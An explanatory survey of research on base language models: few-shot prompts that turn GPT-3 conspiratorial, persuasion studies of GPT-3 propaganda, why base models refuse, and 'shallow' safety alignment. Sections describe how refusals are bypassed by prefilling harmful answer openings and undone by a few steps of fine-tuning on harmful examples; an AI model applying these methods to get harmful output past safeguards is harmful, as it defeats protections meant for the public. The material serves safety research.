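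A few examples in the prompt were enough to make GPT-3's answers conspiratorial. McGuffie and Newhouse first asked it factual questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and its answers were neutral and largely accurate. When they asked whether the anonymous figure behind the theory was really a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence. They then put three conspiratorial questions and answers at the start of the prompt and asked the same questions again. GPT-3's answers were now consistently conspiratorial, and it described the figure as a government insider.

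This is the conditioning described earlier, with a QAnon follower as the likely author instead of an outsider. McGuffie and Newhouse got similar results with invented forum threads in which several extremist characters talked to one another, and with short comments in Russian, although the Russian had more grammatical mistakes.

The study is a series of demonstrations and reports no success rates. To avoid choosing only the best results, McGuffie and Newhouse published only samples from their first or second attempt at a prompt. They did not test whether the texts would influence anyone. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and were more worried about copies of the technology without safeguards. Such copies were hypothetical at the time, but have since become common with the open release of base models.

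### Imitated falsehoods

A year later, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured the effect of a very similar prompt. It used 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, in areas such as health, law and superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

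They call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely in the model's training text. It differs from an error caused by poor learning, such as GPT-3's failure to multiply 1,241 by 123. More training should improve the multiplication, but it may make imitative falsehoods more common, because a better predictor of human text also predicts human mistakes better. The results fitted this expectation. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 37.0% of the questions and the largest to only 20.4%, while a person who took part of the test scored 94%. The open models GPT-2 and GPT-J showed the same decline with size. (One other family in the study, UnifiedQA, had extra training in answering questions, so it was not a base model.)

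The study also compared three prompts on the largest GPT-3 model. The default prompt contained neutral trivia questions. The "helpful" prompt introduced a professor who either researches an answer carefully or declines to comment. The "harmful" prompt, which Lin and colleagues credit to McGuffie and Newhouse, gave examples of someone answering like a conspiracy theorist.

| Prompt | True answers | True and informative | False and informative |
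|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 58.1% | 21.4% | 42% |
| Default | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 10.9% | 87% |

Changing the character in the prompt, with the same weights, raised the share of true answers from 12.5% to 58.1%. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer. The test counts "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, and the professor character often gave that reply. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. A better persona halved the number of confident falsehoods without adding much knowledge, as one would expect if the prompt selects who is speaking without changing what the network has learned.

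The 20.4% is also much lower than GPT-3 would have scored on ordinary questions. For over half of the test, Lin and colleagues tested questions on GPT-3 with the default prompt and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. When they changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, the largest models did well. The filtering also helps explain why the conspiratorial prompt did relatively little damage, because GPT-3 already gave few true answers to the questions selected this way.

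TruthfulQA is a limited measure of how useful a model would be to a deceiver, as Lin and colleagues point out. A successful liar tells the truth most of the time and lies about specific matters, such as a particular victim or policy. A model that repeats myths about broken mirrors and vampires would be little help to such a liar. The test does show that a base model does not favor truth over common falsehoods by default.

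### Whether readers believed the propaganda

Neither study tested whether anyone would be persuaded. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried to find out in 2021. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* evaluated GPT-3 on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 did best on the simplest task, writing many short messages on a given theme with little human help. It could also imitate the style of QAnon posts and rewrite news articles from a new point of view, though the sample of rewritten articles was small. For one task, writing longer stories from a headline, the researchers fine-tuned the model to make its results consistent, so those results do not describe a pure base model.

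CSET's researchers also surveyed people about sanctions on China and the withdrawal of troops from Afghanistan. The share opposed to sanctions doubled after people read five short anti-sanctions messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. Respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, according to *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, an IFLScience article about the study. CSET describes its findings as a low estimate of what such systems could do, but because the researchers selected the messages, the survey doesn't show how much the model contributed.

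Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) made a more careful comparison in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, and had the model write three new versions. They used davinci, the base model. Stanford HAI's summary of the experiment, also titled *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, confirms that they used few-shot prompting.

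A December 2021 survey asked 8,221 American adults about six topics. Respondents gave their opinions on four of them without reading anything, then read an article on each of the other two. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3, a base model given a few examples, therefore produced articles with most of the original propaganda's effect.

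With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the real propaganda. Two of the eighteen articles did not make the intended claim, and without them agreement was 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the original. Better-written prompts had a similar effect. With both an improved prompt and the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. That last figure is probably too high, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the same survey answers that they used to measure persuasion. Some of those articles will have scored well by chance, and a propagandist choosing by eye would not have the survey answers.

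The survey also asked for opinions straight after a single article, and opinions formed this way may fade. The original articles were a modest standard for comparison, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. Still, the experiment supports the earlier point that base models' faults matter less for persuasion than for technical work, because a person only had to discard two articles that did not make the intended point.

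A later study, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), cites an experiment by Spitale and colleagues with 697 people in five countries. Participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were slightly worse at recognising false tweets written by GPT-3 than those written by real users, scoring 0.89 against 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the time of the experiment, the name GPT-3 also covered versions with post-training, so it may not have tested a base model.

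*Generative propaganda* (2025) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It studied a Russian-backed website that had begun using AI to produce its articles. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the site published considerably more after the change, and that readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as credible and persuasive as the old ones. This confirms that propagandists use language models and benefit from them, but it is not evidence that they need base models. There seems to be no comparable survey experiment with a recent base model, so the best measurements of how well base models persuade people still come from GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020.

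## Why some base models refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested three base models and found that all of them refused harmful requests. Until recently, researchers commonly assumed that language models learn to refuse only during post-training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of chat models that Andy Arditi and colleagues published a few months earlier, states that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

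Kissane and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The models were Qwen 1.5 (0.5B) from the Chinese company Alibaba, Google's Gemma 2 (9B) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7B). On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Each group refused only 3% of harmless requests. They acknowledge that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues already had evidence of refusals in two other base models, Llama 2 and Gemma 1.

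A base model that favours no persona should help with a harmful request as readily as it writes a refusal, so a refusal rate of nearly half needs explaining.

### Rates in newer models

Later studies also find base models that refuse, but at very different rates. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* reports the highest rate. It put 200 harmful requests directly to the base and chat versions of three recent models, and the base version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 195, five fewer than the chat version. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal in three somewhat older base models, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a rate for Llama 3.1.

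| Base model | Base version refused | Chat version refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16% | not given | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35% | not given | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | not given | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 98% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 96% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Ministral 3 8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
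| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.5% | 100% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |

One counterexample is a base model from OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the base model showed little refusal behaviour on 60 harmful prompts, while all four later, post-trained versions refused nearly all of them.

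A single refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a base model refuses. The Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of one set of 100 requests and 47.5% of another set of 200, a gap far too large to be chance. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's answers considerably, and they advise against relying on their exact rates.

The older and newer models in the table answered different requests, so a higher refusal rate may not mean that base models refuse more with each generation. The rate for Mistral's models rose from 16% to 29.5%, but this increase is smaller than the gap between the two Llama 3.1 figures and could easily come from the choice of questions. Qwen's rate rose from 35% to 97.5%, an increase more than twice that gap, which probably reflects a real change in the model.

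### Refusals that claim incompetence

Kissane and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and read the answers as a check. This method misses refusals in unusual wording. It also counts answers in which the model declines for a reason unrelated to harm.

LLaMA 1 often refused. Its refusals tended to be short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Some were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", made on the grounds that the model does not understand or cannot help. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model in general and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

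The base models refused only 3% of harmless requests on average, which suggests that their claims of ignorance in response to harmful requests did not come purely from a lack of ability. The comparison is imperfect because the harmful requests may have been harder. But people who don't want to help with something shady often say they don't know how, and a model trained on their text will produce the same response.

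The difference matters for misuse, because a new prompt can remove a persona's reluctance but cannot supply knowledge that the network lacks.

Many answers neither refuse nor help. Mistral 7B refused 16% of the requests in one of Yu and colleagues' test sets and complied with only 42% of those in another. The sets contain different requests, so the two figures cannot simply be added, but they suggest that a large share of the model's answers did neither.

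### A refusal signal shared with chat models

Kissane and colleagues also investigated whether base models refuse through the same internal mechanism as chat models. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a pattern in chat models' internal activity that largely controls whether the models refuse. They also saw this pattern in the corresponding base models, much more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, which suggested to them that pretraining creates the pattern and post-training uses it.

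To test this, Kissane and colleagues took the pattern from each chat model and applied it to the matching base model. When they strengthened it, the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones too. When they suppressed it in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, nearly all refusals disappeared. A pattern from one model would be unlikely to control another unless both used it in a similar way. Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

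The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Strengthening the chat model's pattern still made the base model refuse more often, but suppressing it had little effect. A pattern taken from the base model often produced claims of incompetence, and suppressing that pattern in Vicuna did not stop it from refusing. Post-training may have given LLaMA 1 a largely new way to refuse. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1's limited ability could explain these results, and that they tested only one model of its age.

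The signal transfers less well in the other direction, from base model to chat model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that suppressing the base model's signal in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B lowered refusals only from 98% to 95%. In Gemma 2, refusals fell from 98% to 87%. The study concludes that the signal also transfers poorly in Qwen 1.5, but its figures are more mixed. Suppressing the base signal lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as suppressing the chat model's own signal did, but the base signal was much worse at making the chat model refuse harmless requests.

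Post-training therefore seems to build on tendencies already in the base model and to add new ones, in proportions that differ between models. Qwen 1.5 may have needed the fewest additions because its base version was already closer to an assistant, though one small model is limited evidence.

### Chatbot transcripts in web text

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted many conversations with chatbots online, and later pretraining corpora contain some of them. In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) argues that models trained only to predict text learn from these conversations what a chatbot is like, including which requests it refuses. This would explain why some base models refuse, and also why models from other companies sometimes claim that OpenAI trained them.

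Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and Kissane and colleagues think the model's other sources, such as books and code, are also unlikely to contain ChatGPT's refusals. Yet LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, so leaked transcripts cannot be the only reason that base models refuse. They may have influenced how the newer models refuse, since many refusals from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 read like those of a chat model.

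A second check comes from Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that predates the spread of assistant transcripts. In a follow-up test reported in the comments under *Base LLMs refuse too*, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue format. That is well below LLaMA 1's rate, though Pythia often produced nonsense.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in several of these collections. It does not occur in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. In Dolma, a newer collection close to the one used for OLMo 2, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, or roughly 730 times in 2.6 trillion. In the example dialogues used to post-train OLMo 2, it occurs between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion. The phrase's frequency is a rough measure of how many transcripts a corpus contains,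 but the rates in Dolma and the post-training dialogues differ by four orders of magnitude, far more than the measure's likely error.

Šekrst studied what models write about their own consciousness, not how they respond to harmful requests, and used models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. The results are still relevant to whether scattered transcripts give a base model an assistant's character. Šekrst expected the base version of OLMo 2 to learn to deny being conscious as it trained on more web text, but it never did, even after four trillion tokens. The model had learned how chatbots talk, but it did not usually write as one. Of the passages it wrote in the first person as an AI, 74% came when the prompt was a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was a plain question, only 0.8% of its continuations were written that way.

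Leaked transcripts in the training data look like a weak cause of refusal in base models. LLaMA 1 refused often without them, and OLMo rarely refused even though its training corpus, Dolma, included some. The tests used different requests and formats, so the comparison is rough. A corpus with far more transcripts than Dolma could have a bigger effect.

### Filtered text and added instructions

Lawrence Chan, a commenter on the post, pointed out that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were probably not trained on raw web text. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances".

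Filtering a corpus could make a model refuse even if no refusals were added to the text. In the conjuring example, the manual writer started with a weight of 0.1, and the model explained the trick 11% of the time. If a developer removed nine tenths of the manuals, the manual writer's weight would fall to about 0.01 and the chance of an explanation to 3%. Secretive magicians would then dominate, although their number in the corpus would not have changed.

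Chan first guessed that Gemma refused mainly because of filtering. He withdrew the comment because LLaMA 1 also refused, which suggested to him that ordinary training text could produce refusals. He still thought it plausible that filtering and leaked transcripts help explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

Developers also add text written specifically for training. According to Alibaba's report, Qwen 2's pretraining data included synthetic data made with earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data", and earlier Qwen models were also pretrained on instruction data. Qwen 1.5 therefore probably learned from instructions and answers before any post-training. The experiment hinted at this too, because Qwen's base model worked well with the special formatting of its chat version, while Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until Kissane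 and colleagues slightly changed the speaker labels.

Even a small share of instruction data can add more assistant-style text to a corpus than stray transcripts do. If dialogues like those used for OLMo 2 made up 1% of a pretraining corpus, they would contribute about 24 to 29 occurrences of "as an AI language model" per billion tokens, roughly a hundred times the rate in Dolma. The actual proportion in any Qwen model is not public, and instruction data need not contain refusals. Still, of the three explanations, instruction data seems to best explain a base model that refuses 97.5% of harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* also suggests that filtering or safety-oriented examples in pretraining may explain the refusal rates it reports, but does not test either.

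The evidence can't show how much each cause contributes, because the models in every comparison here differ in more than one of size, age, format and training text. Still, LLaMA 1 and Pythia sometimes refuse, which shows that training on ordinary text written before ChatGPT is enough to produce some refusals.

### Whether refusals contradict neutrality

Kissane and colleagues put each request to their base models in a dialogue, with one label for the user and another for the assistant, and let the model write the assistant's part. The word "assistant" is evidence about who is speaking. Assistants in human writing, whether secretaries, shop staff or fictional robots, are mostly decent and decline to help with crimes. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably portray a "henchman" as much less scrupulous.

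The same follow-up test on Pythia shows how strongly such evidence can affect refusals. With the bare labels, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. The tester then added Vicuna's standard opening, which introduces a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Pythia refused every harmful request, even though the opening does not mention refusing or harm. The weights were the same, and Pythia's training corpus contained essentially no chatbot transcripts to imitate.

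The 100% refusal rate is hard to interpret because many of the refusals were incompetent and the comment gives no figure for harmless requests. If Pythia with this opening also refused to suggest a recipe, the rate would be little evidence that it refuses harmful requests in particular. The direction of the change is still consistent with Askell and colleagues' finding that describing an AI as polite also brings out traits the description doesn't mention. It is also consistent with the 70B Llama 2 results, where the model refused or evaded almost everything with the URIAL prompt but complied when given other examples.

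The prompt may also explain part of the disagreement between Arditi and Kissane. Arditi and colleagues put nothing before the instruction when they examined the internal activity of base models. Without a speaker label, the next line could belong to anyone, so there is less reason to expect a refusal.

1a3orn's experiment supports the idea that refusals can follow from a character. He fine-tuned a Mistral base model on 6,000 questions and answers. In 45% of them, the speaker expressed Catholic beliefs but never refused anything. In another 10%, the speaker refused for reasons unrelated to morality, such as the question being gibberish. The fine-tuned model refused 80% of about forty requests that conflict with Catholic teaching and 8% of forty unrelated ones. When he left the non-moral refusals out of the training data, the refusal rate for requests that conflict with Catholic teaching fell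 to 17%.

The experiment was small, used another language model as judge, and involved fine-tuning, not pretraining. But it suggests that a model refuses reliably when it has learned a character with objections and has also been trained on examples of people saying no. A model could learn both from ordinary web text. One guess in the discussion under the 2024 post is that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online, which would explain why LLaMA 1 and Pythia so often refused by claiming to be unable to help.

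On this reading, most base-model refusals result from persona neutrality. The prompt makes an assistant the likely speaker, and the model predicts what an assistant would say, which may be a refusal. Persona neutrality therefore doesn't imply that a base model will comply with every request.

This explanation can be tested, although a sceptic could object that any refusal can be attributed to something in the training text. If refusals depend on the likely speaker, they should become rare when the text makes an unscrupulous speaker likely. A base model that kept refusing when writing as a henchman, or broke off a story to object to its villain, would have a preference that the neutral account does not predict.

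Qwen3.5-9B is the hardest case because it has no published test of this kind. Suppose its 97.5% refusal rate means that a willing author starts with odds of 1 to 39. Three examples that each favour the willing author ten to one would change the odds to 1,000 to 39, a probability of 96%. The real effect would be smaller, for the reasons given earlier about repeated evidence, and instruction data may have made the assistant harder to displace than this calculation implies. Askell and colleagues showed that training can make a persona the default without any prompt, and enough assistant dialogues in pretraining could do the same to a base model.

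### What "base model" still means

Qwen's base models have had no post-training, but part of the text they learned to predict was written to teach a model to be an assistant. In the discussion of the 2024 post, one side argued that such a model is still an ordinary next-word predictor, and that it matters little whether instruction examples come early or late in training. The other side agreed that the model is trained to predict the next word but objected that it no longer learns only from the internet.

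The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, makes it harder to distinguish base models from post-trained ones because it continues the next-token training used in pretraining, but on example dialogues. Šekrst reports that this stage used about 0.65 billion tokens for OLMo 2, less than 0.02% of the 4 trillion used in pretraining. A developer could put the same dialogues into the pretraining corpus and still call the result a base model. The later stages differ more clearly from pretraining because they reward whole answers that people or a scoring program prefer.

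Readers can therefore tell from the label "base" which kinds of training a developer left out, but much less about what kind of speaker the model will imitate. Someone who wants a predictor of ordinary human writing is safer with Pythia or OLMo, whose training text outsiders can inspect, than with a recent base model whose developer describes its corpus in a few sentences. The label is an equally unreliable guide to misuse, since a base model may refuse almost every direct request or hardly any.

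## How post-training changes the first words of an answer

The chat version of a base model usually refuses harmful requests, and much of the difference between the two models lies in the first few words of their answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this pattern shallow safety alignment, in which safety training changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of its output. They argue that it explains several known ways of getting harmful text out of chat models, and why a little further training is enough to undo their refusals.

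### Comparing two models along one answer

Chat models refuse in very uniform language. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Llama model 50 different harmful requests. Every refusal started with "I", and 96% started with "I cannot fulfill".

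To find out how much of the safety training sits in these openings, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a chat model and its base model separately at each position in an answer. At position $k$ it is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose only two tokens were possible. If the chat model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76. If the chat model gave them 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model 0.5 each, it would be about 0.02.

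To get harmful answers, the researchers had a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards answer all 330 instructions. They gave the base and chat models each instruction with its harmful answer and compared their predictions at every position. If a chat model would break off a harmful answer at the fiftieth token and refuse, its prediction there would differ from the base model's, and the divergence would be high. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than well into the answer, where the chat model predicted roughly what the base model did.

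The curve could also fall because later tokens are usually easier to predict. Earlier tokens narrow the options, so two competent models will often agree more as a text goes on. The curve alone cannot rule this out, but a second measurement supports Qi and colleagues' reading. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening tokens of harmful answers and had it continue. With five tokens supplied, 42.1% of its continuations were harmful, and with forty, 57.0% were. Without a supplied opening, the same model almost never produced a harmful answer. Safety training still had some effect beyond the opening, since over two fifths of the continuations were harmless even with forty tokens supplied.

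### Five words that make a base model look safe

If the opening matters this much, a base model with the right opening should look safe without any safety training. Qi and colleagues tested this by fixing the first words of two base models' answers to the 330 instructions and letting the models write the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. These are the harmfulness rates for three of the five openings they tried:

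| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The Gemma base model produced harmful answers less often with the last of these openings than the Gemma chat model did with no opening (2.1%). Adding five words reduced the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 100 for Llama and several hundred for Gemma.

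Persona neutrality predicts this result, because somebody who has just written "I apologize, but I cannot" is very unlikely to then help. An apology alone is weaker evidence of a refusal, because people also apologise for a late reply before answering in full. With only the apology, both models had a rate of about 14%. Qi and colleagues make the same point without referring to personas. They argue that in ordinary writing a refusal is usually not followed by help, so the model should have learned this pattern in pretraining.

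The experiment's harmfulness rate counts an incoherent answer as safe, so a low rate doesn't mean that the base model went on to refuse well. The experiment also shows only that changing the opening is enough to make answers safe, not that post-training makes assistants safe this way. The evidence for that claim comes from the divergence measurements and from what happens when someone trains the models further.

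### Why training settles for the opening

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to keep the secret of the vanishing coin trick. The probability that the model explains the trick is the probability that it begins an explanation, multiplied by the probability that it finishes one it has begun. If training takes the shortcut of lowering only the first probability, to 0.001, and leaves the second at 0.95, the model explains the trick about 0.1% of the time and appears to keep the secret. But if the text already contains the start of an explanation, the model finishes it 95% of the time.

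The usual training does not distinguish a model that refuses only at the start of an answer from one that would also stop halfway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trace the problem to both stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people have written, and people who object to a request say so at once instead of writing half of a harmful answer first. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers that the model has produced and makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that already opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so the developer rarely has a harmful continuation to penalise.

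Gu and colleagues add two more causes. One is that refusals earn a reward whatever the request was, so the model can learn a single stock opening and use it everywhere. The other is that developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, to protect its general usefulness. They commonly measure that distance with KL divergence, which makes the shortcut attractive for a mathematical reason. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the answers that the trained model would give:

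$$D_{\text{answer}} = \sum_k \mathbb{E}[D_k].$$

Training can make refusals more common with the smallest penalty for changing the model's predictions by making the model more likely to start a refusal and leaving every later prediction alone. Changing the later predictions would add to the penalty without producing more refusals. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, the whole penalty comes from that token. Raising the chance of a refusal from 50% to 99.9% in this way adds a total penalty of about 0.69, however long the answer is.

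In the mixture formula from earlier, such training lowers the weight on personas who would comply but doesn't change what they would write. Text that looks like theirs raises their weight again. Real post-training only approximates this ideal, and Gu and colleagues did not test their causes separately, but the account fits the measurements well.

### Six steps of further training

Shallow safety training should also be easy to undo. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (adjustments of the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

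The chat model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most. It initially gave a compliant opening a very low probability, so the training penalty there was large, and larger penalties generally produce larger corrections. Its predictions for later tokens in the harmful answers needed little correction because they were already about as accurate as the base model's.

After six training steps, the chat model's rate was nearly 20 points higher than the untouched base model's 68.6% on the same instructions. The two conditions differed slightly, since the unmodified chat model scored 0% in one and 1.5% in the other, but that difference is unlikely to explain the gap. The training therefore did more than turn the chat model back into its base model. Most likely, the fine-tuned model rarely refused but still answered questions like an assistant, which base models often fail to do. The high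 rate also supports the earlier suspicion that more thorough fine-tuning would have raised the scores of Wang and colleagues' chat models.

Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues found that the Llama chat model had a harmfulness rate of 23.4% after training to summarise dialogues and 15.4% after training to write database queries. Training on school mathematics problems raised the rate only to 3.3%. The Gemma chat model's rate barely changed, staying between 2.0% and 2.9% after the same three tasks, so this accidental damage varies a great deal between models.

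Qi and colleagues also modified the training method to resist changes to the first five tokens. The method multiplies each token's correction by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes that token more likely than the original chat model did. They set tight limits on the first five positions and loose ones afterwards. After training on harmful examples, the Llama model had a harmfulness rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training, and the Gemma model had a rate of 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. The Llama model still learned to summarise almost as well as under ordinary training. The large effect of protecting five tokens suggests that most of the Llama model's safety did not come from later parts of the answer.

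A company that trains models on its customers' behalf could adopt this method. The method offers no protection for open weights, because whoever downloads them also chooses how to train them.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These findings extend the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Qi and colleagues summarise it as the claim that alignment changes only the format in which a model interacts with its users. On this view, a chat model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and post-training teaches it which of many possible styles to use.

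Later that year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, who also devised the URIAL prompt, compared base and chat models token by token and found that the differences introduced by post-training fade as an answer gets longer. They concluded that fine-tuning might not be necessary for this level of alignment, since examples in a prompt could achieve something similar. Their measurements were not specific to safety. Qi and colleagues found a similar decline on harmful answers and connected it to attacks and to the effects of further training.

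Post-training could be superficial without being shallow, and vice versa. For example, it might change the style of every sentence in a long answer but teach the model no new facts. That would be superficial but not shallow, because shallowness concerns where in an answer the changes occur. The hypothesis that post-training is superficial is also the broader claim, and evidence about refusals supports only part of it.

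Some effects of post-training appear outside the opening of an answer. In Marks and colleagues' coin-toss experiment, for example, the preference showed up in the human's message, where the chat model had no stock opening to use.

### A theorem about consistent continuation

In June 2026 a group of researchers tried to prove that ordinary safety training must be shallow. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from a base model's habit of continuing in the way a text has begun. They call this habit autoregressive consistency and define it very strictly. For any small number $\epsilon$, there must be some position $t_c$ after which the base model always gives the next token of the training answer a probability above $1 - \epsilon$:

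$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{1:t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

The theorem assumes that this holds for the refusals in the training data and also for the harmful answers, where the training uses them.

The proof begins with the last step of a language model's calculation, which turns a raw score for each token into a probability. When one token has almost all the probability, small changes in the scores barely alter the result. With two tokens at 0.5 each, a slight increase in one token's score raises its probability by a quarter of that increase. At 0.99 and 0.01, the same change has about a twenty-fifth of the effect. Lyu and colleagues collect these sensitivities into a matrix $A_t$ and show that its overall size obeys

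$$\lVert A_t \rVert^2 \le 1 - (1 - \epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon.$$

They next assume that adjusting the weights can change the scores only at a limited rate, $C$. The late tokens of an answer of length $T$ can then contribute at most

$$(T - t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

to the gradient in supervised fine-tuning, which is the quantity that determines how training adjusts the weights. A similar limit holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If $\epsilon$ is tiny, so is the contribution of the late tokens, and most of the learning comes from the tokens that begin the refusal.

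This argument covers only the first adjustment, since training could gradually make the late tokens less predictable. The rest of the proof shows that $\epsilon$ grows slowly enough for the argument to apply again at each step, so the finished chat model's late predictions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's.

The assumptions are demanding. Besides near-certain late tokens, the proof requires limits on how sharply the predictions can curve as the weights change, on the size of the gradients and on the total distance that training moves the weights. The limit on distance accounts for much of the result, because a model whose weights have hardly moved will hardly have changed its late predictions. Near-certainty still contributes, since it makes the late changes smaller than the same movement could cause elsewhere. But Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds on the early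 tokens. They do not prove that a model can learn to refuse within the small distance that the theorem allows.

The measured probabilities are also well below near-certainty. Lyu and colleagues measured token probabilities in refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions, using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where a writer could continue in many equivalent ways, and Lyu and colleagues present it as support for a softer version of their assumption. With a probability of 0.5, however, $2\epsilon$ equals 1. The size of $A_t$ is always below 1, so the inequality adds no constraint. The limit on the late tokens' contribution also grows with their number, and refusals can run to hundreds of tokens.

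The theorem is best read as an account of one mechanism in an idealised case. Qi and colleagues' explanation does not require the later tokens to be nearly certain. If the training data contain no answers that start badly and end well, the model is not trained to recover from a bad start. Lyu and colleagues' proof also leaves out reinforcement learning, which many developers use in the later stages of post-training.

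### Training models to turn back

The theorem suggests that training on harmful answers that abruptly turn into refusals might work better. A base model would give such a refusal a very low probability, so the late tokens in these examples would no longer be near-certain and could contribute a large correction. Qi and colleagues had already tried this in 2024. They wrote 256 training examples in which an answer begins to comply with a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse. In the conjuring case, an answer might start with how to hold the coin and then switch, without transition, to "I cannot fulfill your request." Such text is barely coherent, which is why neither human writers nor a safety-trained model would normally produce it.

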